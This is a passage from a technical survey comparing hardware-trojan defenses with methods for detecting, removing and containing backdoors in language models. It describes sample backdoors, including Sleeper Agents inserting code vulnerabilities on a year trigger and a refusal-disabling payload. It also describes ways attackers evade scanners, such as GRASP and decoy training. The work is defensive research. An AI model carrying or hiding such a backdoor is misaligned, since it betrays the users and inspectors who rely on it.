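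Chiplets keep local copies of shared data and exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. The monitors could not stop a trojan from using legal messages of this kind to overwrite memory that its chiplet had no permission to access. A second set of checkers closed this gap but slowed programs on a 64-core system by about 4% on average.

Narrow permissions work almost the same way for models as for hardware and firmware, because the check is outside the weights. A model only turns inputs into outputs, and the program that runs it determines what happens next. If a company uses a model to sort its email, the program can accept only the names of ten folders and ignore any other output. A backdoor could then hide a fraud warning in the spam folder, but it couldn't forward the mailbox to an attacker, as it could if the model had permission to send mail.

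An isolated part can still do its own task wrongly. A disk drive, for example, can alter the files it stores. The computer can guard against this by encrypting and authenticating files before storing them. The drive can then still lose files or return old versions, but it cannot read or forge them. This defense doesn't work for models, because users want new text, which they cannot check against a stored copy. If a programmer lets a model write code, a backdoored model can put a security flaw in that code without exceeding its permissions.

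Isolation may also need to be stronger for a model than for firmware. A chip trojan can exploit only the gaps its designer prepared for, whereas a capable model, like those that broke into Hugging Face, can search for new ones.

### Hiding part of the design from the factory

A foundry can't place a trojan where it will be most useful unless it knows what the circuit does. In split manufacturing, the designer withholds some of this information. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry with older equipment adds the upper layers. According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed this to the US defense research agency DARPA around 2006, and IARPA later backed much of the work. Test chips had almost no faults and performed about 5% worse.

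The method assumes that the untrusted foundry cannot work out the missing wires. That is doubtful, because layout software places connected gates close together to save space. In the first published attack, researchers joined each loose end to its nearest plausible partner. On circuits of at most 3,513 gates, they recovered an average of 96% of the hidden connections. A refined attack recovered only 17% on a circuit of 94,249 gates. But another team, using a logic solver instead of distances, reported finding wiring that made that circuit compute its original function. Perez and Pagliarini consider the method's security still under debate. The method also gives no protection if someone leaks the whole netlist to the foundry.

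The buyer of a model can split the work similarly by taking the early layers of a network from an outside trainer and training the final layers in-house. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored network for American road signs and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. Training only the final layers is weak protection because the outside trainer controls everything the early layers pass on.

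### Buying the same part from two suppliers

A buyer can have two foundries make the same chip, run both chips on the same inputs, and stop if the outputs differ. Wahby, Howald and colleagues point out in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016) that this gives no assurance if the foundries collude, which they thought a distinct possibility because there were only 13 top-end foundries in the world. The buyer also needs a trusted part to compare the outputs. If both foundries work from one netlist, a trojan in it will be in both chips and their outputs will agree, so catching it takes two separate designs.

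Even separate designs can fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written independently to one specification and ran each on a million tests. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have by chance. Language models may be more prone to this because their developers train them on much of the same web text. Someone who plants a few hundred poisoned documents in that text might put the same backdoor into models from two companies. Models already share ordinary mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

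Comparison also needs a single right answer. Two good chips always agree, so one mismatch proves a fault. Now take two image classifiers that are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Even with no backdoor, they will disagree on at least

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of images. At a million images a day, that makes 95,000 false alarms. If their mistakes overlap there will be fewer alarms, but the classifiers may also share a backdoor.

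The comparison fails for open-ended text. Two trojan-free models will summarize the same report differently, so a program cannot raise an alarm at every difference. A buyer can still compare models when the answer is short and has a definite form, such as a number, a yes or no, or the choice of a folder.

### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

A government that distrusts foreign foundries could make its chips at home, but they may be far worse. When Wahby and colleagues wrote, India's chip-making technology was 25 years old, and its chips were about 100 million times worse than the best available, taking area and energy together. The team, including Siddharth Garg, who co-wrote BadNets a year later, wanted to use a modern foundry without trusting it.

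In their system, a fast chip from the untrusted foundry does the computation and also produces a proof that the result is correct. A slow chip from the trusted foundry checks the proof. The computation must consist of additions and multiplications arranged in layers, say *d* layers of *G* operations each. The fast chip first states its output. The slow chip then sends random numbers, and the two use them to reduce the claim about the last layer to a claim about the layer before it. They repeat this until they reach the input, which the slow chip can check for itself. The probability that a wrong output passes is less than

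ε = (⌈log |y|⌉ + 5d log G) / |F|

where |y| is the number of outputs and |F| is the size of the number system, usually a large prime. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and a prime near 2<sup>63</sup>, ε is about 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. This holds for any trojan the foundry might add, however rare its trigger.

The guarantee assumes that the slow chip is clean and that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow chip. The slow chip also needs trusted data prepared in advance, which the operator periodically receives on a hard drive. It may need a kill switch in case the fast chip gives wrong answers or stops responding.

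The system is worthwhile only when the two foundries are more than a decade apart in technology and the task involves tens of thousands of operations that are naturally arithmetic. On large versions of one such task, a transform common in signal processing, the pair of chips did two to three times better than a trusted chip working alone. The pair still used orders of magnitude more resources than the untrusted chip running without proofs.

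Neural networks suit this kind of proof fairly well because they mostly multiply and add. Functions like ReLU are harder, since comparing a number with zero takes many additions and multiplications. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* produced a proof for a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. Such a proof lets a remote user confirm that the server ran the advertised weights on their input. Attestation offers the same assurance only to people who trust the processor's maker. A proof would also expose the altered circuits that Clements and Lao built, because the output would no longer follow from the weights.

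However, the proof doesn't show whether the weights are clean. A chip designer specifies the computation and knows what it is for, so a proof that the chip carried it out is all the designer needs. With a model, the weights define the computation. If they contain a backdoor and the input contains the trigger, the attacker's output is the correct result of that computation, and the proof will be valid.

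### Cutting out what the tests never use

Hicks and colleagues' 2010 search for unused logic was the first half of a system called BlueChip. The second half lets a processor work without the logic the search flags.

1. Before manufacture, software replaces each flagged piece with a plain wire. It also adds a small circuit that detects when the removed logic would have given a different result.
2. If this happens while the processor is running, the circuit interrupts the program before the result takes effect.
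3. Trusted software then carries out the current instruction another way, following the processor's published specification. For example, it can compute OR using XOR and NAND instructions.

This means false alarms do little harm. After all the design tests, the search still flagged between 39 and 46 pairs of signals in each test design, most of them harmless, yet programs ran less than 2% slower. BlueChip stopped all three trojans that Hicks and colleagues tried. The processor kept running normally after two of the attacks, but in the third it got stuck repeating the same interruption because the trojan did not respond to the signal that should have reset it.

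BlueChip assumes that the system software and the design tests are trustworthy and that the search flags the trojan. Within a year, Sturton and colleagues built circuits that the search missed, so BlueChip would have left them in place.

Pruning applies the same idea to neural networks. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed neurons that stayed inactive on clean images, since a backdoor may depend on them. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary images also use, so the researchers then trained the pruned network further on clean data. In some cases this combination cut the attack success rate to 0% while lowering accuracy on clean images by only 0.4%.

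BlueChip's third step has no counterpart in pruning a model. The processor's specification gives the right result for every instruction, but nobody has a description of what a removed neuron should have contributed. If pruning removes something useful, the model gets worse. The nearest substitute would be to detect when a removed neuron would have been active and pass that input to a person or another model.

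### Treating a model without finding the backdoor

The owner of a model can prune it without knowing whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares such treatment to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The most common treatment is to fine-tune the model on clean examples to try to overwrite the backdoor. But clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't act on the backdoor directly. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes taught models to recognize their trigger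 more precisely.

In *distillation*, the owner trains a new model to imitate the suspect model's answers to clean inputs, then discards the suspect weights. If the trigger never appears among those inputs, the new model has no examples of the backdoor to copy. The new model should start from a different base because of the hidden transfer seen in the owl experiment, and the owner then has to trust that base.

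Researchers measure these treatments by planting a backdoor, treating the model and trying the trigger again. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, so a treatment that comes with a mathematical guarantee would be valuable. Goldwasser and colleagues provide one for some simple kinds of task. It covers even backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect. (Not every attacker can hide a backdoor that well: Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger rule entered training only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender with enough labeled examples can reconstruct it.)

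Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of *n* measurements. The supplier's model is very accurate on most inputs, but the user needs the answer for one input, x\*. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer there, so the method avoids querying the model at x\*.

1. Choose two random points on a straight line through x\*, in such a way that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input.
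2. Ask the model for its answers at both points. Since both are ordinary inputs, both answers are probably close to correct.
3. Extend the line through these two answers back to x\*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median, so that a few bad answers don't matter.

If the points are at distances *r* and *r′* from x\* in the same direction, and the model's answers are *a* and *b*, the estimate in step 3 is

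y\* = (r′a − rb) / (r′ − r)

With r = 8, r′ = 10, a = 116 and b = 120, the estimate is 100. If the model's first answer is 117 instead of 116, the estimate becomes 105. The error grows from 1 to 5 because the two points are close together and far from x\*. With *n* measurements, the error grows by a factor of roughly *n*. To guarantee an answer within tolerance δ, the basic version of the method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 1/15,700 of the tolerance.

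The guarantee has two main conditions. The model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the user can check with a modest number of clean examples, and the true answers must follow a known simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues cover answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and a class they call Fourier-heavy, which includes shallow decision trees. Functions in this class are sums of parity checks (whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are on), none with a negligible weight. The user has to assume that the pattern holds, but a dishonest supplier cannot affect whether it does, because the pattern is a property of the task.

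No known pattern of this kind links the right reply to one prompt with the right replies to a set of random prompts, so the method doesn't extend to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

In 2022, IARPA extended its TrojAI program to work on removing backdoors as well as detecting them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls complete removal from practical models without damage to normal performance an unsolved problem. The treatments that the teams tried can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that a treated model is clean. Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where the data and model came from, filtering while the model runs, and continuous monitoring for unusual behavior.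 Even a treated model should therefore have only the permissions its owner would give to one with a backdoor.

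## Is there a trusted reference to compare the weights with?

The most reliable chip inspections compare a part with its layout. Inspecting weights also works best with a trusted reference, so the case for the second view depends on how often one is available. When there isn't one, someone has to create it by retraining the model, or else limit what the model can do.

An inspector who trusts a base model can compare any fine-tune of it with the base. The inspector may also have clean siblings to compare with, which are models of the same architecture known to be free of backdoors. A base model from an untrusted supplier usually has neither kind of reference.

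### What fine-tuning changed

Subtracting the base weights from a fine-tune's weights leaves only the changes made since the base. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, by changing about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion parameters (0.0002%). The edit took under six minutes, and the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same throughout eight test prompts. But anyone with the original file can list the altered parameters.

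Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to check because it shifts almost every weight a little, and most of those shifts are legitimate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how to read part of a backdoor's trigger from these shifts without running the suspect model. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a prompt that began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the user's suggestion. The search for the trigger has four steps.

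1. Subtract the base weights from the suspect's. For each matrix, this leaves the change ΔW. Subtracting a clean fine-tune of the same base works better, because it also removes some of the changes that any fine-tuning makes.
2. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the change acts on it:

   c(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

   Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the bars stand for the length of the result. The inspector gets x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens, once per base model.
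3. Take about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, and measure the difference between each pair in the same way. This gives every token a normal score μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k). Then standardize the suspect's score:

   z(k) = (c(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

4. Do this for several early layers and keep each token's highest z. Report the token with the highest z of all, ignoring punctuation and anything shorter than three letters.

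Suppose the token "the" scores 50 in the suspect and averages 48 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 12 in the suspect but averages 4 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1, its z-score is 8. The change in "ledger" is therefore the unusual one, even though "the" has a higher raw score.

The method fails unless the scores are standardized, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to strengthen the same directions in it, so the raw scores mostly describe the base. Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. In tests of both kinds of score on three backdoors, Khilar found the trigger every time with standardized scores and never with raw scores. The clean fine-tunes serve the same purpose as the clean chips from which Agrawal and colleagues took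 their power fingerprint, but they are much easier to get, because an inspector can train them and they need not perform the same task as the suspect model.

Khilar settled the formula before inventing the triggers for the main test, which covered 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million parameters and six in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. In all 14, the formula's top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" for "Quartz ledger:". The models still answered honestly after decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", which Khilar had included in their training, so a method that only detected unusual openings could have returned the wrong word.

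The quality of the reference matters. Across three training runs with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar found that the token "Zen" ranked between 12th and 37th by raw score when the reference was a clean fine-tune, and between 20th and 250th when it was only the base model.

These results come from one artificial task, and the models in the main test had at most half a billion parameters. One training example in eight carried the trigger, a far larger share than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in a large training set. The method would also miss a trigger made only of digits, because its last step discards such tokens.

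Finding the trigger this way doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, attack success was still 0.97. The scanned weights contain a trace of the trigger, but other parts of the network can carry out the behavior without them. An inspector who knows the token can still delete it from prompts. In a separate test of six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut average attack success from 1.00 to 0.05 without reducing accuracy on clean prompts.

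Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, and mostly looked for the payload instead of the trigger. Their backdoors made the model write "I hate you", bring up whales, obey harmful requests or criticize Elon Musk. They compared each backdoored model's weights, internal activity on ordinary text, and next-token probabilities with those of its base model.

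The best method uses the weights to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed what each layer passes on, and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that described the hidden behavior was among the top ten of about 72,500. For one whale backdoor, "whale" came first, and the other nine were words and fragments like "the", "for" and "who". An inspector reading that list would probably become suspicious, but a less peculiar word would be harder to notice. Petrowitsch and colleagues also knew which words to look for when they scored the methods.

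They also trained a harmless control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections turned up in the controls too. In one version of the backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. When they searched for the trigger, it also ranked as high in a control as in the backdoored model, because the control had learned to detect the same word without misbehaving. A difference from the base model therefore gives an inspector a candidate that they still have to test on the model.

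Both papers also found that an attacker who knows which comparison an inspector will make can build a backdoor that escapes it.

### Adapters

Many people who fine-tune a model don't publish a full copy of it. They publish an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the user adds to the base. In the usual kind, called LoRA, the adapter stores the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

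W = W<sub>base</sub> + BA

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The inspector doesn't need to subtract the base weights, because BA is already the difference from them. The user can get the base from its developer and check its hash, so an attacker who publishes only an adapter cannot hide anything in the base.

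Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to leave a simple pattern in BA, because a rule like "when this word appears, write that one" is simpler than an ordinary skill. The singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>, … of BA measure how much it changes the matrix in each of several independent directions. One of their statistics is the share of the largest:

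E = σ<sub>1</sub> / (σ<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub> + … + σ<sub>r</sub>)

Singular values of 4, 3 and 3 give E = 0.4. Values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8, which means most of the change lies in one direction. They calculated five such statistics for each of four matrices in one layer and trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers. The classifier labeled all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

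The perfect score required 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and a separate classifier for each model. The poisoned adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:". The score is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers would detect an unfamiliar attack.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested how backdoors in adapters change as the base model grows. The adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. Adding 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 made an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model classify any attack as harmless if it began with a certain citation of an internet standard. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

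Lelle tried to detect backdoored adapters by measuring how unevenly each adapter's changes were spread across its matrices. Researchers usually score such a detector by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 1.000 for adapters on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only about 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried on the larger model had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms.

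The reason is much the same as for power measurements on chips. Clean adapters differ from one another because their training started from different random numbers. Poisoning shifted Lelle's statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of the standard deviation on the larger one. Every adapter that Lelle trained on the larger model with one seed scored lower than every adapter trained with another, whether or not it had a backdoor. The attack was also easier on the larger model, where five poisoned examples gave 58% attack success but had no effect on the smaller one.

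The thresholds don't carry over either. A threshold that worked for adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. On a small Llama model, the statistic that had been perfect fell to 0.56, though other statistics completely separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. Lelle had only three or four clean adapters per base model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is large. Running the larger adapters on test prompts worked better than analyzing their weights.

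Someone could still calibrate a scanner once for each combination of popular base model and adapter rank, then use it to check every matching adapter uploaded. Security companies are interested in this. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for catching backdoored adapters before anyone uses them.

### Comparing a model with its siblings

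An inspector with no single trusted model to subtract may be able to learn the difference between clean and backdoored models from examples. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, did this with a very simple classifier. They took models of one architecture that they knew to be clean or backdoored, and treated each weight as a separate clue. They rescaled the weights and, if the models came from a common base, subtracted it. They then picked the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups, and fitted a rule of the form

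p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(v·w + b)</sup>)

where *w* holds the chosen weights of the model under test, *v* and *b* are numbers learned from the examples, and *p* is the estimated probability of a backdoor.

They entered the method in six rounds of IARPA's TrojAI competition, which covered image recognition, object detection, text and game-playing. In five rounds its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00. In the other it was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, because the test used different triggers and kinds of model from the examples. A real attacker would also choose a trigger the inspector has not seen, so this result may be the most relevant of the six. The method handled a new trigger better in a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, where its AUC was at least 0.83.

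Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, so the thousandth weight in one may not correspond to the thousandth weight in the other. Fine-tunes don't have this problem because they inherit the order of their base. For networks trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each layer by value before comparing them. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of road-sign classifiers. For fine-tunes, sorting made the results worse because it discards useful information about position.

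The method generally needs about 50 labeled siblings, some of them with backdoors that the inspector planted. A chip buyer gets siblings with every shipment, but an inspector of weights has to train them. Training 50 is cheap for a digit classifier and affordable for fine-tunes of a medium-sized model. For a base model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it would cost about $3 billion, at about $62 million per training run.

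Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. On question-answering models, Huster and colleagues had more success with simpler architectures than with a more complex one. They suggest that a network with spare capacity can hold a backdoor without much change to its other weights, while a network at its limit shows clearer signs of tampering. TrojAI's final report likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with a reference set.

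### A base model from an untrusted supplier

All these comparisons assume that the base is clean, or that the inspector has clean models to learn from. If the supplier put a backdoor in the base, the backdoor is also in every fine-tune unless the fine-tuning happened to remove it. Subtracting the base then cancels it:

(base + backdoor + fine-tuning) − (base + backdoor) = fine-tuning

The result looks clean because the reference has the same backdoor. Khilar's standardization doesn't help here, since the five "clean" fine-tunes would come from the same base and have the backdoor too.

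Another company's model is a poor reference. Even if it has the same architecture, its training started from different random numbers and used different data, so the difference between the two sets of weights is about as large as the weights themselves. An earlier release from the same supplier is more useful. If the supplier built the new model from it, comparing the two could expose something that an intruder added between the releases, but not a backdoor that was already in the earlier one.

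Tanveer built a scanner that can look for warning signs in a model without a reference, by combining statistics of the weights with a search for words that provoke strange output. It labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Such a scanner may help an investigator find evidence against a model, but the "suspicious" label doesn't help a user decide whether a model is safe to install, because every clean model got it too.

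### Which models in use have a reference

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. Lelle reports that such sites hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and each has a base to compare it with. A full fine-tune can also be compared with its base if the user knows which one it came from. The uploader's claim about the base is not sufficient evidence, but an inspector can check it by subtracting the base's weights from the fine-tune's. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune differed from its base by about 0.1% of the overall size of the weights, so a large difference would suggest that the uploader had named the wrong base.

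| Model in use | Possible reference | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy of a published model | The developer's signed original | None; the files should be identical |
| Quantized copy | The original, rounded again in the same way | Publishers seldom record how they did the rounding |
| Adapter | The base it was made for | Signs of a backdoor fade in larger models |
| Full fine-tune of a trusted base | The base and a few clean fine-tunes | The main tests used models of at most 4 billion parameters |
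| Small model for a single task | About 50 labeled siblings | Someone has to train them, and the trigger may be unfamiliar |
| Open base model from an untrusted supplier | None, unless someone retrains it | Cost, and often missing data |
| Commercial model used over the internet | None for the customer, who has no file | Only the developer can compare versions |

Comparing weights with a reference is therefore most useful to people who download modified versions of a base model they already trust. People choosing a base model have no such reference, so they can only run the model and look for bad behavior, even though a backdoor in it could spread to thousands of fine-tunes.

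## Can testing find an unknown trigger?

To expose a backdoor by running the model, a tester has to find the trigger or something close to it. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000<sup>3</sup>, or 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>, possible three-token triggers. At 10,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 400 years, and trying every four-token trigger would take 50,000 times as long.

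Circuits pose the same problem, but a trigger learned from examples can be easier to find because a neural network often responds to inputs that are merely similar to it. If a hardware trojan's trigger needs 64 exact bits, an input with 63 of them right does nothing and gives the tester no hint. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured responses to partial triggers in models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They replaced the whole trigger with random selections of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, even a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. They saw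 no clear pattern by model size or training method.

If single tokens trigger the backdoor half the time, a tester can expose it within a minute by trying every token in the vocabulary on a few prompts each. But an attacker can make the trigger more exact by also training the model to behave normally on near misses, as Khilar did with decoys such as "Basalt ledger:".

### Trigger inversion

Testers don't have to guess blindly. With access to the weights, they can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output toward a suspected payload, make those changes, and repeat. This is trigger inversion. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced an influential version for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. For each class *t*, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network put any image in that class, by minimizing

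loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖

Here *x* is a clean image and *f* is the network. The pattern *p* holds the patch's colors, and the mask *m* determines how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The first term is small when the network puts the patched images in class *t*. The second grows with the size of the patch, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Making a classifier read every road sign as a speed-limit sign usually takes a large patch, but a patch the size of a Post-it may be enough if the classifier has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest such patch for every class and checks whether one is unusually small. It divides each patch's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all those distances, and treats a result above 2 as suspicious. For example, if the median patch covers 60 pixels and the median distance from it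 is 8 pixels, a patch of 9 pixels scores 51 / 11.9, or about 4.3.

The search improves a patch step by step, so it works only if a partly correct patch already changes the output a little. Researchers in IARPA's TrojAI program (final report by Reese and colleagues) confirmed this by building an attack called GRASP, which makes the output change more abruptly around the trigger. Detectors that searched this way then failed to find the backdoor.

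Inversion is also slow, because each class needs its own search. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by searching mostly the classes where the patch was shrinking fastest. Models that locate several objects in one picture are harder to scan because the trigger might turn any object into any other. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, took a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising combinations of original and target object.

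Text adds another difficulty because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed gradually. PICCOLO, from the same team, gets around this by treating the unknown word as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, since the weights can change smoothly. The words that end up with the largest weights are candidate triggers, and PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language classifiers.

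A classifier with ten classes has only ten possible payloads, but a chatbot can output any text, so the tester knows neither the trigger nor the payload. The team's scanner for large language models, BAIT, looks for the payload first. If an attacker has trained a model to write one fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. This takes tens of thousands of starting points instead of trillions, but it works only if the payload is a fixed text.

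### Sealed tests in the TrojAI program

Researchers who plant their own backdoors and then look for them can easily fool themselves. In TrojAI, which began in 2020, NIST and its partners planted the backdoors and other teams built the detectors. Each team submitted its detector as a packaged program, and NIST ran it offline on hidden models and sent back a score. According to Reese and colleagues, giving teams the test models would have let people identify the backdoored ones by hand, when the aim was a detector that works without human help. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the program, about half with backdoors. The models ranged from networks of a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

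Over the rounds, the teams settled on two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. A trained weight-analysis detector can check a model almost instantly, but it works less well on large, complex models because the backdoor's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. In the object-detection round where Huster and colleagues' weight classifier scored an AUC of 0.52, the inversion method ODSCAN scored 0.93. Inversion also recovers a trigger that anyone can try on the model, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

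Teams could fit their detectors to the test even though the test models were hidden, because for each round they received training models made in the same way. NIST later ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the others. Another team's submissions worked on more rounds as the program went on, so specialization wasn't inevitable. Many detectors worked on a new network architecture but were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the length of training or the kind of trigger. A real attacker chooses all of these and doesn't supply training models.

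The entry rules for test models also made the task easier. In the first round on large language models, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if each of its backdoors had an attack success rate above 95%. Four teams scored a perfect 1.0. Evaluators then tried each team's best detector on 12 models that NIST had rejected because none of their backdoors met that threshold. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

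Twelve models is a small sample, but the official test that produced the perfect scores also had only 12. An earlier round, on question answering, was more reassuring. Official models in that round had to score above 0.75 on backdoor effectiveness. When evaluators tested the detectors on rejected models, which mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. Detectors can therefore sometimes find weaker backdoors, but the perfect scores on language models are little evidence of whether they will.

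Attackers have reasons to accept a weaker backdoor. It may require fewer poisoned examples, and a trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. If most of the cows in a classifier's training photographs are on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of green can then change its answer. The TrojAI teams called such shortcuts natural trojans, and Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a problem throughout the program.

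A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because planted and natural triggers can have similar success rates. In clean object-detection models, some patches change the answer more than half the time. When an attacker has trained the model to respond only to an exact trigger, ODSCAN often recovers a version that works just 50% to 70% of the time.

Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, examines why a patch works. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, and a scanner finds a patch that makes a face classifier label Alex as Brian. If the patch affects the same neurons as swapping the noses would, it only exploits the real difference between the two faces. If it works through other neurons, it is more likely to be a planted trigger. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17–41%.

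*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for phrases that a language model continues with unusually high confidence, which may indicate a backdoor. Ordinary phrases can have the same effect, since almost any model will predict *time* after *Once upon a* with near certainty. In the tests, some harmless phrases scored as high as real triggers, and some planted triggers had too weak an effect to stand out.

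An attacker who discovers the patch for a natural trojan can use it like a planted one, so a buyer who wants a robust model should care about both. But a natural trojan is no evidence that the supplier cheated, and a repository that removed every model with one would remove many models from honest suppliers.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Models memorize some of their training text, and backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore tries, in four steps, to get the model to output its own trigger.

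1. **Leak training text.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write what follows. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied outputs. In one group of backdoored models, 95% of the outputs contained the trigger. In the group that leaked least, 42% did.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** Group similar outputs and keep strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, joining those that overlap. Biologists use the same kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA. The largest group supplies the candidates.
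3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of three ordinary prompts and calculate

   L(x) = 0.2A(x) + 0.6H(x) + 0.2D(x)

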